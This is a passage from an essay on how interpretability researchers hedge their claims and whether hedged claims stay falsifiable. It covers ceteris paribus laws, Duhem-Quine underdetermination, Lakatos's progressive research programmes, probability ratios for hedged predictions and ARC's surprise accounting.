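Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, recommend restrictions of this sort. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she may conclude that the intervention works "under tested conditions". This does not justify concluding that she has found the refusal mechanism,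 or that the intervention will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

Limiting a claim to "tested conditions" is sound advice, but the phrase is ambiguous. If it means the exact prompts the researcher ran, the claim only records what happened and makes no prediction. If it means prompts drawn in the same way from the same source, a new prompt drawn that way can contradict the claim.

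A hedge that restricts a claim's scope can leave the claim falsifiable but exclude the tests that matter most. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss a model that translates English into Spanish and has to give "doctor" a gender. They imagine training texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that activates on these men may be detecting doctors or detecting men. The model is biased if the neuron detects doctors and the model uses it to choose the masculine form. If the neuron detects men, the model may only be expressing a gender the text has already given. The claim "On the training texts, this neuron detects doctors" is falsifiable, because the neuron might not activate on doctors in those texts. But no result from those texts can favour it over the claim that the neuron detects men. To distinguish the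 two claims, a researcher needs a sentence about a female doctor or a male nurse, which the hedge excludes.

Sometimes researchers restrict a claim because they have learned where it fails. Lee and colleagues mention a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusal that was found on chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text. Adding "in chats" to the claim afterwards narrows it, but anyone can still test it on new chats.

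Whether a claim that something exists can be tested depends mostly on the number of candidates. "Some head copies names" can be refuted in a model with 144 heads by checking each one, but there are too many directions to refute "some direction represents truthfulness" this way. A researcher who has only the second kind of claim can instead predict the result of a search, such as "This procedure, applied to 1,000 groups of dictionary entries, will find at least 20 circles." Finding only 12 would refute that prediction but not the claim that the circles exist, since the procedure may have missed some.

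### Other things being equal

Philosophers call claims with open-ended exceptions *ceteris paribus* laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". A standard example is that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price rises. Taken literally, this is false, because a natural disaster or an outbreak of irrational behaviour could prevent the rise. Adding "unless something interferes" allows for such cases, but Earman and Roberts (1999) point out in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that this threatens to reduce the law to the claim that the price will rise unless it doesn't. The claim "Ablating this head lowers accuracy unless other heads compensate" has the same problem if the only sign of compensation is that accuracy didn't fall.

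Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey tried to rescue ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") laws in 1995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes their proposal, which compares the ceteris paribus clause to a cheque that is worthless if the promise behind it can't be kept. Anyone who uses the clause promises to explain every exception by some other factor, with evidence for that factor beyond the exception itself. The law must also explain at least something. By this standard, Wang and colleagues were right to look for the backup heads instead of assuming that they existed.

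Earman and Roberts reply that absurd laws can also meet Pietroski and Rey's conditions. Their example is "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is plenty of independent evidence for that structure. Every other exception can be explained in the same way. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz showed that the conditions require little more than a deterministic, independently identifiable cause for every outcome.

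That is a strong assumption about markets or people, but almost trivial for a neural network. The same weights and input give the same output, apart from rounding errors, and a researcher can inspect every step in between. For any head, she can find other components whose activity accounts for a failed ablation. Pietroski and Rey's test is therefore easier to pass in interpretability than in economics, and a claim that a head handles names could pass it even if the head has nothing to do with names.

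One solution is to state the exceptions in full. Earman and Roberts discuss the philosopher Carl Hempel's observation that predictions of planetary orbits assume that only gravity acts on the planets. Stating this assumption doesn't require an endless list of exclusions, from magnetism and friction to angels and devils, because the force in Newton's second law is the total force on a body. For two bodies, it is enough to say that the total force on each equals the gravitational pull of the other. Earman and Roberts regard this as an explicit condition for applying the theory, which leaves Newton's laws themselves without exceptions.

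The hedge "provided that all the other contributions stay the same" can make a hypothesis about a transformer untestable. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's score for a name is the sum of its components' contributions. So with this hedge, the claim that removing a head lowers the score by the head's own contribution is true by arithmetic. A useful hedge names particular heads that researchers can also ablate, as Wang and colleagues' hedge did.

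The phrase "other things being equal" causes less trouble when it is meant literally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes clauses that require other factors to stay constant from clauses that require disturbing factors to be absent. Researchers can test a claim with the first kind of clause by randomised experiment, without listing the other factors, because random assignment tends to balance them between the groups. Someone studying a network has even more control, because she can ablate one head while leaving the prompt, the weights and all the earlier activations exactly as they were.

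"Other things being equal" requires only the factors that the ablation doesn't influence to stay constant. If heads in later layers change their output in response to the ablation, that change is one of its effects, so other things were still equal. A researcher who predicted a drop in accuracy "other things being equal", and meant it literally, therefore can't defend the prediction by citing compensation if accuracy doesn't drop. She would need a clause that excludes interference, and she would have to say what counts as interference.

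Philosophers disagree about how explicitly a researcher must state the exceptions covered by a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, argue that the clause makes otherwise unproblematic claims untestable, and that scientists who use it are really referring to more respectable claims. Lange (2002) replies that no wording is fully explicit. A chemist could replace the clause with "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer", but readers would still need background knowledge to decide what counts as a network solid.

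Lange doesn't accept every excuse. He imagines someone who says she can run a mile in four minutes, then adds a condition after each failure, such as "except on this track" or "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". People soon realise that she hasn't committed herself to anything. Lange argues that in an established science, training and practice settle which factors count as interference, even if nobody writes them down. This defence is weaker for interpretability, where researchers still disagree about basic choices such as whether to ablate with zeros or averages.

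In *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, Glymour (2002) takes a position between these two. He suggests that at least some ceteris paribus claims can be verified or refuted "in the limit": an investigator who keeps collecting data will eventually settle on the right answer, but may never know that she has reached it. That gives little guidance to a researcher who has run 50 ablations and has to decide what to publish.

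### Blaming something else

A researcher can also leave her hypothesis unchanged and blame an auxiliary assumption. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought this was always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts his example of an experiment by Léon Foucault on the speed of light. If light consists of particles, it should travel faster in water than in air, and if it consists of waves, more slowly. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem objected that the prediction for particles also relied on assumptions about how water acts on them. The experiment showed that either the particle hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions was wrong, but not which.

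The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all beliefs. Someone who believes there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, can conclude that she was wrong about the houses. She could also conclude that she was wrong about what brick looks like, that she is on another street, or that she is hallucinating. Quine thought some of these conclusions were more sensible than others, and that people prefer the one that disturbs their other beliefs least. He regarded this preference as a fact about psychology and convenience, not a rule of logic.

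The philosopher Larry Laudan considered the argument overrated. An editors' commentary printed with Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarizes his view as "either true but innocuous or dramatic and false". Logic alone never forces anyone to give up a particular hypothesis, but that doesn't make every way of saving one equally reasonable.

When the orbit of Uranus did not match Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Nobody found it, and the oddity had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

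The proposal of Vulcan was wrong but respectable, because astronomers could look for the planet. Popper held that scientists should accept an auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes their whole system easier to test, and the proposals of Neptune and Vulcan both meet that condition. Proposing a planet that no instrument could detect would have been an ad hoc rescue, which removes the conflict with observation and has no other consequences.

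In *Science as Successful Prediction* (1970), Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, applied this idea to whole series of revisions. He called a series theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. A series that is not both is degenerating. The prediction of Neptune was progressive in both senses, but the prediction of Vulcan was only theoretically progressive.

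By this standard, Ranadive and colleagues' claim that class selectivity matters only early in training was a good revision, and so was Zhong and colleagues' account of which networks use the Clock. Both revisions imply results that the original claims did not. The suggestion that many layers could store a fact is a weaker revision because it doesn't predict where the next edit will fail.

Lakatos also held that scientists can't falsify a theory until they have a better one, because without an alternative, an apparent refutation shows only that nobody has found a way to rescue the theory yet. This seems too strict for interpretability, because if random networks pass a test as often as trained ones, the result no longer supports a claim about what training produced, even if nobody has a better explanation. Duhem's worry was that a failed prediction may be the fault of some other assumption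 rather than the hypothesis. Researchers can often address this by testing the suspect assumption separately, as Csordás and colleagues did with their method of searching for linear subspaces.

Researchers can also rescue a hypothesis from contrary evidence by changing a definition. Lakatos complained of revisions that offer only a "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which resolve a contradiction by changing what the words mean. Olah's redefinition of linearity does reduce the hypothesis's content, though the hypothesis still rules out some results. A hypothesis with a new definition is still a new hypothesis, so researchers have to check whether the evidence for the old one supports it.

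### What a hedge costs

Probabilities make it possible to compare a precise claim with a hedged one. Suppose the researcher studying the name-copying head measures how often activation patching changes the answer to the inserted name, as a percentage from 0 to 100. She considers three claims:

- **Vague:** the head has something to do with names. Every result is equally likely, so each one-point interval has a probability of 1/100 = 0.01.
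- **Precise:** the result will be between 60 and 80. Each one-point interval in that range has a probability of 1/20 = 0.05, and everything outside it has a probability of zero.
- **Hedged:** the result will probably be between 60 and 80. She puts 90 per cent of the probability there and spreads 10 per cent over the whole range. Each one-point interval inside has a probability of 0.9/20 + 0.1/100 = 0.046, and each one outside has 0.1/100 = 0.001.

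A result of 72 favours the precise claim over the vague one by 0.05/0.01, or 5 to 1, and the hedged claim over the vague one by 4.6 to 1. A result of 45 shows that the precise claim is false. It doesn't rule out the hedged claim, but it favours the vague claim over the hedged one by 10 to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the hedged and vague claims would give the hedged one a probability of 82 per cent after a result of 72, and 9 per cent after a result of 45.

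The same calculation works for any hedge. If she spreads a share *s* of the probability over the whole range, a result inside her predicted interval favours her claim by 5 − 4*s* to 1, and a result outside it counts against her claim by 1/*s* to 1.

| Share spread over the whole range | Result between 60 and 80 | Result outside |
|---|---|---|
| None (precise) | 5 to 1 in favour | Claim refuted |
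| 10% (hedged) | 4.6 to 1 in favour | 10 to 1 against |
| 50% | 3 to 1 in favour | 2 to 1 against |
| 90% | 1.4 to 1 in favour | 1.1 to 1 against |
| All (vague) | No change | No change |

A researcher who adds a small hedge loses little if she is right and gains little protection if she is wrong. Strictly speaking, the hedge makes her claim irrefutable, because no result has a probability of zero. Popper recognised that all statements of probability have this problem, and proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as forbidden.

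If she says "probably between 60 and 80" without giving the share, she can choose it after seeing the result. After a result of 72, she can act as if the share had been zero and take the full 5 to 1. After a result of 45, she can act as if she had spread all her probability evenly over all 100 points, and lose nothing. Together, these choices assign a probability of 0.05 to each of the 20 points inside the range and 0.01 to each of the 80 points outside, for a total of 20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.01 = 1.8. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so no single claim, however weak, could justify the way she treats both results.

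These ratios also assume that she chose the range before seeing the result. Otherwise, after a result of 72, she could claim to have expected something between 71 and 73, and the evidence would seem to favour her by 50 to 1. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, has proposed a method that charges for such choices. In ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the rule is:

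total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

ARC scores an explanation by adding two terms, both measured in bits of surprise. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*), so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The first term counts the choices that went into the explanation, and the second measures how surprising the facts remain once someone has accepted it. A better explanation has a lower total.

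Under this rule, a hypothesis gets no credit for a range chosen after the result. The scale contains five separate ranges of 20 points, so picking the one that fits adds log₂ 5 = 2.3 bits. The range also makes the result of 72 less surprising by the same amount, so the total is unchanged. The narrower range of 71 to 73 is one of 50, so it adds 5.6 bits and removes as many. The range lowers the total only when a second result also falls within it.

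ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. ARC compares four explanations for this.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
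| Also, wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations. Specifying that the last gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes another 15 bits, one for each pair of matching gate inputs, and by itself hardly reduces the surprise. Adding the last pattern, which takes 7 bits, shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs. One of the two must be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise is left.

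The method adds the bits needed to state a hypothesis, including its hedges, to the bits needed to describe the results given that hypothesis. If a researcher explains a failed ablation by naming eight compensating heads out of 141, specifying those heads takes more than 40 bits, so naming them lowers the total only if it shortens the description of the results by more than that. Saying only that "something compensated" adds almost no bits, but it makes the details of the result no easier to predict. The method also doesn't assume that a neat explanation exists. If a network has memorised its answers, a table of those answers is an acceptable explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total.

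The main difficulty is deciding what the alternatives were. Specifying that a gate is an OR gate takes 1 bit because the circuit's gates could only be AND or OR. There is no comparable list of the algorithms that a language model might have learned, and different lists would give different numbers of bits. ARC has also written an explanation of this type for the models that find the largest of several numbers. Its estimates of accuracy are much closer to the true figure than the guarantees from proofs, but ARC expects to revise them if someone points out structure that the explanation missed. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk on related work, the team has since turned to the theory of simpler networks with random weights. The team conjectures that one can estimate a quantity from a network's structure at least as well as by running the network on random inputs.

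### How soon to demand precision

All of this assumes that researchers have a hypothesis worth testing. Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, think that interpretability researchers often don't have one yet. A physicist can design an experiment to decide between two theories of gravity because the plausible theories are few and well understood. In a young field, nobody may have thought of the right hypothesis yet. A physicist trying to explain the sun's energy in the 1800s would have missed nuclear physics, and testing the available explanations more severely would not have helped.

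Olah and Jermyn are also wary of numbers in a field like this. Some papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to an interesting property, and measure it carefully without establishing that it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own group. Summary statistics suggested that a change to the training of sparse autoencoders was very promising, and the researchers found that the statistics were misleading only later, when they looked at the features themselves.

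They suggest looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it can't be noise or an effect of the instrument, instead of running a significance test. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells and the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1 are examples. Hooke didn't need error bars, and his evidence would be no weaker if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

This is a good defence of exploration, but it doesn't remove the need for falsifiable claims. "This pattern comes from the network" is a hypothesis about internals, and it would be false if the same pattern appeared when the network had random weights. Olah and Jermyn accept this point for saliency maps. The pattern also doesn't establish what the structure is for. They write that one could argue over how to interpret the curve detectors' weights, and precise predictions are useful in that argument.

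Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They count an explanation as part of mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the network itself rather than the larger system around it, refers to real entities inside the network, traces a continuous chain of causes, and is falsifiable. "Some features are directions" would not count as such an explanation. This definition conflicts less with the view of Olah and Jermyn than it may seem to, because it covers finished explanations and they mostly describe how to find one.

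Falsifiability only gets an explanation admitted. To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose a list of virtues with mathematical definitions. Precision is on it, as the average logarithm of the probability that an explanation would give to the data if it were true. For the patching experiment, this comes to −4.3 bits for the precise claim, −4.9 for the hedged one and −6.6 for the vague one. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider three other virtues more important:

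- **Simplicity**, which they measure by the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- **Fruitfulness**, the probability that the explanation gives to data nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary**, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit would improve the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity.

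Ranking fruitfulness above precision makes sense, since a precise explanation may be wrong. The formula for being hard to vary is close to ARC's total with the sign reversed, so it too penalises a researcher who adds exceptions to fit the data. But it compares an explanation only with slightly different ones. In ARC's circuit, if a researcher knows only that the last gate is an OR, noticing one more matching pair of gate inputs brings no benefit and slightly worsens her total. Her explanation is therefore hard to vary when judged by single additions, even though adding 22 observations would give a far better one.

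Lee and colleagues want developers to use interpretability to evaluate models, for example to find the cause of an error and repair it. This requires interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They argue that many causal claims fall short in three ways. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours. The same change may have different effects on similar inputs. Several features may also influence one behaviour, with no principled way to tell which is the real cause.

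Side effects and inconsistent effects can refute a claim about a feature if the claim specifies what intervening on the feature should do. Finding a side effect refutes "This feature controls refusal and nothing else", and finding that a feature's effect varies between similar inputs refutes a prediction that the effect will be the same. When several features influence one behaviour, the claims about each may all be testable and all pass, which is the problem Méloux and colleagues found with XOR. Lee and colleagues ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Researchers can't guarantee that a network contains a stable unit with predictable effects, but they can set the criteria before they run the experiment.
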